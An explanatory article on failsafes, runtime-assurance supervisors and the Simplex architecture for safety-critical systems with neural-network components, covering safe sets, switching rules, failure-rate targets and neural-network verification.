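# Failsafe Mechanisms and Supervisory Algorithms for Safety-Critical AI Systems

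## What are failsafes and supervisors, and what can they guarantee?

When something goes wrong, a failsafe brings the system to a safe state, a condition in which it can stay without causing harm. A supervisor watches whatever normally controls a machine and overrides it when danger is near. Both are used in safety-critical systems, whose malfunction can injure people or damage property or the environment. Supervisors have attracted new interest because cars, aircraft and robots now contain learned components, such as neural networks, which get their behaviour from training on data and which engineers struggle to verify in advance.

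A railway signal is a simple failsafe. In a common design, a relay (an electrically operated switch) must receive current before the signal can show green. If a wire breaks or the battery runs flat, the relay switches off and the signal turns red, without anyone having to notice the fault. This works because stopping the train is safe and because most faults cut the power, which turns the signal red. But a stray live wire touching the relay's circuit could turn the signal green with another train ahead. Railway engineers insulate against this. They also wire the relay to need both a positive and a negative circuit, so that two stray wires would have to touch it at once to cause the failure. Even this signal is therefore failsafe only with respect to the faults its designers considered.

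An airliner at cruising height has no equivalent of a red signal to fall back on, and cutting the power to its controls would make matters worse. It has to be fail-operational, meaning that it can keep working after a failure, perhaps in a reduced way. Confusingly, aviation calls this "fail-safe" too. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance on certifying airliner systems, designers assume that any single element may fail on any flight, however improbable, and show that no such failure would be catastrophic. They do this with spare engines and hydraulic systems, kept separate so that one failure does not cause the next, and with warnings and procedures for the crew.

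Whether a safe state exists, and how hard it is to reach, depends on the machine. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that a ground vehicle, or an aircraft that can land vertically, may stop in a safe place, while a fixed-wing aircraft needs something like a loiter circle and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit. Loitering is less safe than being parked, if only because the aircraft eventually runs out of fuel.

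### The parts of a supervisor

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert. A device that reacts only to broken equipment would not have intervened, because the problem was the unconscious pilot. Hobbs and colleagues use the rescue to introduce runtime assurance, the practice of keeping a system safe by checking and overriding its commands while it runs.

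In this case the pilot was the primary controller, the capable but unverified part that normally runs the system. In newer designs a learned component often has that role. The supervisor needs four things. A monitor tracks the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and in many designs also the command that the primary controller proposes. A decision rule determines whether the primary controller may stay in charge, and it must trigger while recovery is still possible. A backup controller, simpler than the primary one and verified beforehand, takes over when the rule triggers. In the F-16, it levels the wings and pulls up. Finally, the supervisor needs sole access to the actuators (the motors, brakes and control surfaces that move the machine), because it can't reliably override a primary controller that can reach them by another route.

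Hobbs and colleagues write this arrangement as a function that takes the current state *x* and the desired command *u*<sub>des</sub> and returns the command sent to the machine, *u*<sub>act</sub>. The actual command must first keep the system within its safety limits and then, as far as that allows, stay as close as possible to the desired one. The function does not depend on how the primary controller chose its command. This is the main attraction for AI systems, because the supervisor does not become harder to verify as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the verification each time they retrain or replace the network.

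A supervisor also adds expense, components that can fail and openings for an attacker. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller would do the job, or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. They expect designers to already have some trust in the primary controller and to use the supervisor for extra confidence.

### Three meanings of "guarantee"

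People who call a supervised system "guaranteed safe" may mean that a mathematical theorem has been proved about it, that its probability of failure has a known bound, or that its developers followed a prescribed process. Each claim rests on different evidence and could be false for different reasons.

The theorem is the most sweeping of them. In the terms of Hobbs and colleagues, a supervisor whose output is always verifiably safe protects the entire system for all time, whatever the primary controller does. A car heading for a wall shows what such a result looks like. Let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *b* the deceleration that the brakes can deliver. The car can still stop as long as

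*v*² ≤ 2*bd*.

The states that satisfy this inequality make up the safe set, meaning the states from which some available action can keep the system within its limits forever. A short proof shows that a supervisor which brakes fully before the inequality fails will never let the car hit the wall.

The guarantee then depends on *b*. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that deliver 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. On ice that reduces *b* to 2, it needs 100. A supervisor that waits until 25 metres remain will brake as designed, but the car will hit the wall because the mathematics, though correct, relied on a false assumption about the brakes on that road. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold where the real system departs significantly from it.

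One remedy is to prove the result for a range of conditions, such as any *b* between 2 and 8. The theorem then covers icy roads, but the car has to start braking 100 metres from the wall even on a dry road, and the guarantee no longer holds if *b* drops below 2. The proof also assumes that the sensors measure *d* and *v* correctly, that the computer runs the rule in time, and that the code matches the rule in the proof. Such assumptions are harder to state when the model is learned. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict the effects of actions, notes that a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions of validity, whereas a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises from them.

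A probability bound applies to equipment that may break. The usual measure for a protective device is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from an industry group for the safety standard IEC 61508, works through an example from the process industry. A computer acts on a two-out-of-three vote of pressure sensors, and either of two valves can shut off the flow. The calculation uses the failure rates of the parts and gives a probability of failure on demand of 0.00129, or one failure in 777 demands. A less favourable assumption about faults that affect several sensors at once changes this to one in 717. If the yearly tests also miss some hidden faults (the example assumes that testing the valves reveals 85 per cent of them), the result is one in 295. These changes in assumptions raise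 the estimated risk by a factor of 2.6, although the hardware is the same.

In the first calculation of that example, the computer accounts for roughly one part in 700 of the total, and the valves for most of the rest. The computer's share is so small because the formula counts only random hardware failures, such as a worn valve or a dead circuit, and not mistakes in the program. Such a bound is false if the failure rates are wrong, if the spares share a weakness that the analyst assumed was rare, or if the device fails for a reason that the calculation left out.

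Following a prescribed development process is meant to cover those omitted reasons. Engineers call the resulting failures systematic. They come from errors in specification, design or programming, and they recur whenever the same conditions do. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508's first part, states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be estimated. It nonetheless allows a developer to claim the target failure rate for a safety function after meeting all the requirements. Similarly, where an aircraft system has too many states to test, the FAA accepts "development assurance", which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

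A claim of conformity is false if someone skipped a review or invented a test record. The greater worry is that a product can conform and still be dangerous. The IEC committee says its requirements are based on experience and judgement gained in industry. Inferring from compliance with the process that a product fails less than once in a thousand demands is only as reliable as that experience, and industry has had far less of it with neural networks than with conventional software.

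A working supervisor needs all three, because strength in one does not make up for a gap in another. In the example of the car and the wall, the theorem covers the braking rule, the probability bound covers the brakes and the computer, and the development process is the reason to believe the program carries out the rule.

### Target failure rates

No system is free of risk, so engineers need to know how much is acceptable. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, defines safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and a safe system as one whose risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. The tolerable level differs between commercial and military flights of the same aircraft. Developers usually present their evidence that a system meets this level in a safety case, a structured argument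 that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, expresses targets as four safety integrity levels. The 61508 Association lists these levels as follows for devices that only have to act occasionally.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the device reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 |
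| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

All three results for the pressure system fall within level 2.

A probability of failure per demand means little unless we know how often demands arise. A device that fails once in 500 demands, and faces one demand every ten years, allows an accident about once in 5,000 years. If the same device guards against a controller that makes a dangerous error every day, the interval falls to about 500 days. For this reason, IEC 61508 uses per-demand figures only where demands come at most once a year, and counts dangerous failures per hour for devices that work more often or continuously. A supervisor over an error-prone learned component may well need the per-hour measure. The IEC draft also sets a floor of 10⁻⁵ per demand, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, on the target for any single safety system,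 because that is the best currently achievable for relatively complex equipment. The published edition of the standard dates from 2010; voting on its successor closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's 2026 notice under the same title.

Aviation's best-known safety target is that a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. The FAA traces the figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for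 each. The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately. The FAA treats meeting it as some evidence of compliance, though not necessarily sufficient, and separately requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe.

### Safety, reliability and security

Hobbs and colleagues define reliability as freedom from errors and failures, and safety as freedom from harm. A railway signal stuck at red is unreliable but safe for the trains it holds. A neural network that misreads the same kind of road marking in the same way every time may be consistent and still steer a car into a barrier. Supervisors are meant to keep a system safe, but they sometimes make it less reliable, because each needless intervention interrupts a system that was working properly. Safety and reliability are harder to separate in an aircraft, since losing a function in flight can itself be a hazard.

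Safety engineering has largely left security, meaning protection from intentional harm, to separate standards. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that its safety analysis covers. The IEC draft requires developers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but refers them elsewhere for detailed countermeasures. The failure rates above therefore don't account for deliberate attacks. They assume that faults occur by chance and that separate channels seldom fail together, but an attacker can choose when to act and target whatever the channels have in common. For example, a second valve protects well against wear but does very little if someone can send both valves the same false signal.

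## Why do ordinary safety methods fall short for learned components?

Engineers build the safety case for railway signals and flight controls through steps that assume people wrote down what the system should do before building it. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so most of these steps produce much weaker evidence for it.

An emergency braking system that detects pedestrians shows the difference. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes one built in a simulator and presents the safety case for its neural network. A radar detects objects ahead of a car on a country road. If the car would reach an object in less than four seconds, the network decides from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. If it is, the car brakes as hard as it can.

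### The ordinary chain of evidence

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, listing the ways the system could hurt someone, how severe the harm would be, and whether anyone could still prevent it. This list determines what the safety case must show. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for an automated braking system. It might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It might also brake when nobody is there, which can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

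Engineers then turn the hazards into written requirements precise enough to test the finished system against, such as the four-second rule. Time to collision is distance divided by closing speed, so at 20 metres per second the rule takes effect 80 metres from the object.

Next, programmers link each piece of code to the requirement it serves. This lets them find missing functions, as well as code that serves no requirement and may do something nobody expects. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the aerospace company Collins, Cofer (2020) summarizes the aim of the aviation software standard DO-178C as showing that the software implements its requirements "and nothing else".

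Testers write tests from the requirements and record which parts of the code run, a measure called structural coverage. Code that never runs indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that should not be there. This works because a conventional program usually treats all inputs that follow the same path through the code in the same way. Tests at 3.9 and 4.1 seconds exercise both outcomes of the four-second rule, and there is little reason to expect the program to behave differently at 2.7 seconds than at 3.9.

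The last part of the safety case is the failure rates for the camera, radar, computer and brakes. These rates give the probability of a breakdown, while the earlier steps are meant to find design mistakes.

### What changes with a neural network

Of the ordinary safety methods, hazard analysis works best for learned components, because missing a pedestrian is dangerous whatever the cause. But a system with a learned component can miss a pedestrian even when the camera, the computer and the code all work as designed. The car industry has a separate standard for such cases, called "safety of the intended functionality".

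The requirements change more, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Borg and colleagues instead specify how often the network may be wrong, allowing it to miss up to 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. The network processes at least ten images a second, so one miss matters little if the next image corrects it. But misses are not independent, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one image is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If they were independent, the chance of twelve in a row would be about one in 70 trillion. When Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a different detector in a simulator, glare from a low sun made it miss a pedestrian for twelve frames in a row.

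Tracing code to requirements fails almost completely for neural networks. A network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusts to reduce errors on examples. A reviewer can confirm that the multiplication is correct, but can't point to the numbers that implement "identify pedestrians" or show that the rest do nothing else. Cofer concludes that nothing in such a component's source code can be traced to design intent. As an example of unintended behaviour, the National Academies report shows a photograph of a school bus that a well-known network labels an ostrich after someone has changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

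Structural coverage, the share of a program's code that tests run, is easy to achieve for a neural network and nearly worthless. A typical image network performs the same operations on every image, so one image can run all the code. Some researchers instead count how many neurons (the network's computing units) the tests activate. But neurons act in combination, and tests can activate every neuron at least once while leaving almost all the combinations untried.

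Hardware failure rates don't apply to the network either, because it does not wear out. Its errors are systematic, so an identical copy on a spare computer will normally make the same ones. Its measured error rate depends on which images the testers chose. The National Academies committee notes that an error rate of 5 per cent is excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, whereas critical subsystems may need failure rates below 10⁻⁹. It considers this gap essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone. The comparison is loose, since mislabelled photographs are not accidents, but that difference is very unlikely to account for a gap of seven orders of magnitude. Road testing alone can't close the gap either, as a later section explains.

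This evidence also depends on whether the data resemble the world. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a network trained on German road signs. It recognised 96 per cent of German test signs, 88 per cent of Belgian ones and 82 per cent of Chinese ones, even though the test excluded types of sign not found in Germany. Borg and colleagues trained their network on simulated images, and warn that this particularly limits the value of the examples without pedestrians. A simulator includes a limited range of animals and traffic cones, and real roads can always have others. Engineers normally deal with such limits by restricting a system to an operating domain, the conditions they designed it for. With images, it is hard to tell where the domain covered by the training data ends, because any two photographs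 differ in thousands of pixels.

### Silent failure

When a conventional program goes wrong, it often crashes, stops responding or returns an error code, so other parts of the system can react. But a standard image classifier produces an answer for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data, and may give a wrong answer a high confidence score. Yang and Wang call this silent failure.

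One study tested a pedestrian detector in 100 ordinary simulated drives and 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The safety rule required the detector's confidence in any pedestrian within 30 metres to stay above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. In the difficult drives, the detector broke this rule 31 times without any internal warning. A separate monitor caught 29 of these cases and raised no false alarms in the ordinary drives.

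The count of 31 includes some mild cases. In one, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the detector's confidence dipped for three frames, but it never lost the person completely. The two cases that the monitor missed were worse, because the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor checked whether the detector's output was steady, and it was. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian a statue. That is easy to check in a simulator, which records what each object is. A car on the road has no such record, so it would need another way to recognise pedestrians, which is the task the detector was meant to do.

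Engineers' main options are to try to verify the network itself, keep it out of critical functions, or put a supervisor around it.

### Verifying the network itself

A proof can cover every image within a given range, including images no tester would think to try, whereas a test covers only one. A proof also works before the system goes into service and does not depend on the system being able to reach a safe state.

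The leading tools track ranges. Suppose a neuron computes 2*a* − *b* from the brightness of two pixels, with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool passes these ranges from layer to layer. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for anything else, no permitted change to the image can alter the answer. Often the ranges are too wide to show this, because many neurons depend on the same pixels and can't all reach their extremes at once. The tool then splits the problem into cases, for example with a certain neuron switched on or off, and tries again. In the worst case, each extra neuron doubles the number of cases.

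Ladner and colleagues report that the winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Tools of the same general type also performed best in 2025. But the entrants vote on which problems to include, so a score of 94 per cent does not mean the tools could verify 94 per cent of the networks in use.

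Verification is most convincing for small networks with few inputs. ACAS Xu is a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the situation, and engineers can specify what the advice should be across whole ranges of inputs. The original checks of its ten properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The verification competition now allows less than two minutes for each.

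Camera images are much harder. The brake built by Borg and colleagues and the detector tested by Yang and Wang both use versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors. The competition also includes a YOLO network, but it takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels, and the team that proposed it had replaced its main part with a much smaller network. The competition's largest network has 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but it appears in just 18 problems, some of which allow only a single pixel to change.

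Training a network to make proofs easier also lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results on one set of small photographs for networks trained this way. The network with the highest provable accuracy labelled 84 per cent of images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66 per cent that the label would stay the same if each pixel's brightness changed by up to 2 parts in 255. For changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the best network by the same measure labelled 57 per cent correctly, and the tool could prove that the label would hold for 35 per cent.

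Deciding what to prove is a deeper difficulty. A mailbox or thick fog changes an image far more than these limits allow. The proofs also start from labelled images, so they show that the network's answer is stable around those images but not that it will be right for new ones. Some researchers get around this by connecting an image generator to the network. In one example, the tool varies an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, instead of thousands of pixels. This is closer to what engineers want to know, but the result only covers images that the generator can produce.

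The tools also make mistakes. The competition recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. This would help with tools written by AI, which are already competitive. A team at Stony Brook University took second place with a verifier it built in two months, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

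### Keeping it out of critical functions

Engineers can also avoid making safety depend on a network that nobody can verify. This lets them keep using the ordinary chain of safety evidence, requires no new theory, and sacrifices little where conventional software does the job well. According to the National Academies committee, a review by the international standards committee for AI noted that some safety standards explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning.

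Neural networks overtook earlier methods of image recognition by a wide margin in 2012, so banning them from the brake might leave it without pedestrian detection good enough to use. A ban would prevent deaths from the network's mistakes, but people whom the brake would have saved would die. It is the cautious choice only if it would prevent more deaths than it would cause.

It can also be hard to say which functions are critical. Collins Aerospace supplied the verification competition with networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. A mistake in such an estimate wastes time and money if the airline uses it only to add inspections, but could leave a worn part in service if the airline uses it to postpone them. How critical the emergency brake is depends on the type of error. The driver remains responsible and can make up for a missed pedestrian, but can't undo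 a sudden stop on an empty road.

### Putting a supervisor around it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that a critical component's behaviour must be understood almost completely, which they consider infeasible for AI. They would therefore trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they call for "safe use of AI" in place of "safe AI". Cofer similarly argues that in aviation the network may still behave unexpectedly, but the design around it should prevent this from affecting safety.

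Protection systems are not new. A plant's shutdown valve closes on excess pressure whether a worn part or a programming mistake caused it. But engineers ordinarily also specify, trace and test the critical software behind such a device, and their reliability calculations mainly cover breakdowns. The new step is to rely on a supervisor instead of proving that the primary controller is safe. Engineers accept that the controller's neural network contains design errors they can't find, and the safety case depends on the supervisor catching every dangerous one for as long as the system is in service.

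Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick from records of similar valves, but they have no comparable record for a newly trained network. The network's error rate may also change with the weather or the next round of training. Retraining it to remove one error may introduce others, whereas replacing a worn valve restores the original design.

The approach also requires a supervisor that is easier to verify than the network, which Cofer lists as a potential problem. In his demonstration, a network steered a taxiing aircraft, using camera images to estimate its distance from the centreline. To provoke unsafe behaviour, the team trained the network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon. Monitors calculated the same distance from satellite positioning, motion sensors and conventional image processing, and slowed or stopped the aircraft when necessary. Such monitors were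 possible because there are simpler ways to measure an aircraft's position.

No simple instrument detects pedestrians. A supervisor could brake for every object that the emergency brake's radar detects, but then the car would also stop for traffic cones. Borg and colleagues instead added a monitor that rejects camera images unlike the training data. This reduces needless braking, but it might also reject a pedestrian who looks unusual. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, see this as a general problem for autonomous vehicles. Any system that acts in the world needs an accurate model of its surroundings, but these vehicles get theirs from learned perception, whose accuracy nobody can assure.

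### When a supervisor is not worth adding

Hobbs and colleagues still want designers to have some confidence in the primary controller, even though their theorem holds whatever that controller does. A real supervisor will miss some dangerous errors, and it will miss more of them if the controller makes them often. Frequent errors would also trigger so many interventions that few people would want to use the system.

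Hobbs and colleagues rule out a supervisor where a simple controller would do or exhaustive verification is possible, and advise against one where ordinary simulation and testing can provide enough confidence. If a failure would threaten neither safety nor the mission, a supervisor may be a needless complication, and it can increase the evidence required for certification. For the remaining cases, critical systems that need a complex or neural controller that ordinary methods can't certify, they say only that a supervisor "may be appropriate".

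The pedestrian brake meets these conditions. A mistake can kill, no simple program recognises pedestrians well enough, and nobody can verify the network exhaustively. But the conditions leave out Cofer's question of whether a simpler monitor exists, and there may not be one for recognising pedestrians.

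## How does switching to a backup controller keep a system safe?

When a simpler monitor exists, the best-known way to build a supervisor around it is the Simplex architecture. It switches from the primary controller to a verified backup while the backup can still keep the machine out of danger.

Simplex predates concerns about neural networks. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe it as a way to upgrade factory and defence systems whose operators were afraid to change working software. Such systems often run the same program on several computers and act on the majority's output. This protects against a broken computer but makes upgrades awkward. If engineers install a new version on a minority of the computers, the others always outvote it. If they install it on the majority and it has a bug, the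 whole system fails. Simplex allows the versions to differ and checks their effect on the plant. Sha and colleagues compare this to an airliner's pressurised air and oxygen masks, which work differently but both keep passengers alive. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated the design on a vapour-deposition process used to make semiconductors. The same reasoning applies when the new component is a neural network.

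### The safe set and the switching rule

The car from the earlier example is now heading for the wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can decelerate it at 6 metres per second squared. Its only safety limit is that it must not touch the wall. The constraint set contains every state that meets this limit at the present moment, including one where the car is 10 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second. That car will crash, because it needs 33.3 metres to stop. The safe set excludes all such states, where the distance to the wall is less than the stopping distance, *v*²/(2*b*), for speed *v* and braking deceleration *b*.

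The supervisor relies on a property called forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if the machine, once inside the set, stays inside for as long as that controller is running. For a car approaching a wall, the set of states with enough room to stop is forward invariant under full braking, because each metre travelled reduces both the distance to the wall and the remaining stopping distance by a metre. The set is not forward invariant under driving at constant speed, because the wall gets closer while the stopping distance stays the same.

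The states that the supervisor can treat as safe therefore depend on what the backup controller can do. If the obstacle were a parked lorry, a driver 25 metres away might still steer round it, but a backup controller that can only brake would hit it. The supervisor has to use the set of states that its backup can handle, which Phan, Grosu and colleagues call the recoverable region in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. If a wall blocks the whole road, steering doesn't help, so the recoverable region is the same as the safe set.

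A supervisor that waited until the car reached the edge of this set could act too late, because it only checks at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.2 seconds, and the primary controller could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared in between. The switching rule is that if the worst possible command could take the car out of the safe set before the next check, the backup takes over now. With *T* for the time between checks and *a* for the greatest acceleration, the primary controller may continue only if

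*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b* ≤ *d*.

The first two terms add up to 4.04 metres, the distance the car could cover before the next check. By then it could be travelling at 20.4 metres per second and need another 34.68 metres to stop. The backup must therefore start braking once the wall is less than 38.7 metres away, which is 5.4 metres more than the car's stopping distance from its current speed.

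A supervisor that checks each command before it takes effect can be less conservative. In Phan and colleagues' design, the supervisor switches to the backup only if the proposed command would take the system out of the recoverable region. If the primary controller proposes holding the car's speed for the next 0.2 seconds, the car can continue until 37.3 metres remain.

The proof that the rule works uses induction, going from one check to the next. Suppose the car is inside the safe set at some check. If the rule lets the primary controller continue, even the worst command leaves the car inside the set at the next check. If the rule triggers, the backup brakes, and the car stays inside by forward invariance. The car also cannot leave the set between checks and come back, because once it has too little room to stop, no command can restore that room. The same argument applies at every later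 check, so a car that starts in the safe set never leaves it and never hits the wall.

The primary controller appears in this proof only through the greatest acceleration it can command, which is why its inner workings don't matter.

### What the proof assumes

The table shows what happens to the car travelling at 20 metres per second when one assumption fails and the others hold. In each case the car hits the wall even though the supervisor follows its rule.

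| Assumption | Example of a failure | Distance needed to stop | Distance left, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is correct | On a wet road the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 6 | 50.0 m | 38.7 m |
| The state is known | The speedometer reads 18 m/s | 33.3 m | 31.9 m |
| The backup works | The brakes take half a second to respond | 43.3 m | 38.7 m |
| The computation is on time | The next check comes after 0.5 seconds, while the car accelerates | 36.8 m | 28.5 m |
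| The primary controller has no other route to the actuators | It keeps the accelerator pressed, which cancels 2 of the 6 m/s² | 50.0 m | 38.7 m |

Engineers can enforce the last two assumptions inside the machine, and they can test the backup before each trip. The model and the state are harder to guarantee, because they depend on the road as well as the car. A breakdown, such as a burst tyre, can also make a correct model wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software failures well, but that a physical failure may change how the system responds, so that the original design no longer works. Errors in the estimated state need separate treatment because they raise problems of their own.

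The induction also requires the car to start inside the safe set. If a child steps into the road 15 metres ahead, the car is outside that set before the supervisor can act. To rule this out, the model would have to include where people might appear, and the car would have to slow down beside every parked van.

Designers can allow for errors by adding margins, but the margins add up quickly. A supervisor that allowed for both the wet road and the slow brakes would have to act 66.3 metres instead of 38.7 metres from the wall.

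### Calculating the safe set in advance or during operation

For the car, a single inequality describes the safe set, and checking it takes almost no time. Engineers can sometimes derive such a formula for more complicated machines, but Hobbs and colleagues note that the methods for doing so do not generally scale to systems with many variables. These methods also tend to give a set much smaller than the true safe set, so the supervisor intervenes in many states from which the machine could have recovered.

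The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre while the machine is running. At each check, the supervisor calculates what would happen if the primary controller carried on until the next check and the backup then took over. If the simulated machine stays within its limits and ends in a condition already known to be safe, the primary controller may continue. For the car, that condition is standing still. A short simulation can support a guarantee with no time limit because the car takes 3.3 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second and can then stay where it is.

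This reduces the work engineers must do in advance, because a small safe set, such as "stationary and not touching anything", is much easier to find than a large one. It also makes it easier to adjust to changing conditions. If the road turns wet, the supervisor can put a new braking figure into the simulation, whereas a set calculated in advance would need recalculating. But the computer must finish the whole simulation before the next check, and a small error in the starting state or the model can grow more over a longer simulated manoeuvre.

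Hobbs and colleagues also point out that a simulation usually checks only separate moments, so it does not strictly prove that the machine stays within its limits between them. At 20 metres per second, positions calculated every tenth of a second are up to 2 metres apart, so the simulation could miss a collision with a narrow post. Shorter time steps or an extra safety margin can deal with this.

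A single simulation is enough only if the model predicts exactly one outcome. If wind, worn tyres or sensor noise could change the result, the supervisor has to calculate the whole range of states the machine might reach and check that all of them are safe. This can take too long for complex machines.

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, according to Phan and colleagues, a primary controller that had issued a dangerous command stayed off until someone re-enabled it. This makes sense for a faulty upgrade, which an engineer has to repair anyway, but is less suitable for a neural network that makes one bad choice in an hour and otherwise drives well.

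The simplest automatic method is to return control to the primary controller as soon as the switching rule no longer triggers. With the car, this causes a problem almost immediately. After 0.2 seconds of braking from 38.7 metres away, the car is travelling at 18.8 metres per second with 34.8 metres left. The rule requires only 34.5 metres at that speed, so the primary controller regains control. If it accelerates again, the backup has to take over at the next check.

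Engineers call this rapid switching chatter. The induction proof holds for any number of switches, so the car still stops in time if the assumptions are true. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out actuators, interrupt other onboard equipment and give passengers an unpleasant ride.

The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for keeping it. Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. At that speed, the backup takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, but it hands back control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. In another of their systems, the supervisor simulates the primary controller for several steps and returns control only if the switching rule would not trigger in that time. They found that the exact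 settings made little difference to the system's behaviour. Safety does not depend on the settings, provided the supervisor never returns control when the rule would trigger at once.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, used a similar method to balance a real pendulum upside down. Their monitor calculates an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated safe set. The backup takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index falls to 0.1. On a rover they also built, a person must acknowledge each emergency stop before the network can drive again. Another way to avoid chatter is to correct the primary controller's commands gradually near the edge of the safe set, instead of replacing them.

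### Using a backup that nobody has verified

The standard design needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. Proving safety is easy for a car approaching a wall, but it may not be easy for a group of aircraft converging on the same point. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking each backup plan just before the system might need it.

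At every step, the primary controller proposes a command, and the backup controller computes a plan that begins with that command and ends in a safe state. For the car, the plan might be to accelerate for 0.2 seconds and then brake to a stop. A verified checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it and the car carries out the proposed command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the car follows the next command in the previously stored plan, which here is to brake.

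The proof is again by induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, it remains safe as the car follows it, and the checker replaces it only with another safe plan. The system therefore stays safe even if both controllers are neural networks and both are wrong. Engineers still have to verify the checker, and it needs an accurate model of the system.

A checker that rejected every new plan would satisfy this proof, but the primary controller would never be in charge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the supervisor never intervenes if the primary controller only proposes commands from which recovery is possible, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the checker always accepts it. Real planners will sometimes miss a safe plan that exists, so some needless interventions will remain.

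In one test, 12 simulated robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The checker rejected plans 10 times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units; the minimum allowed was 1.7.

A second test used a detailed simulation of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup was a version of the ACAS Xu networks, designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet. With the checker, the closest distance was 1,602 feet, above the required 1,500. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the planes more than 5,000 feet apart. The checker allowed them within 1,600 feet, so they could fly much closer to their intended routes. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision. With the checker, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout and never came closer than 1,500.5 feet.

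A margin of half a foot was possible only because the simulated aircraft behaved exactly as the checker's model predicted. Real aircraft flying in wind would need a wider margin. Mehmood and colleagues added uncertainty to the simpler robot model, and calculating the range of possible positions for seven robots took about 2 milliseconds. They did not report a similar test for the F-16s.

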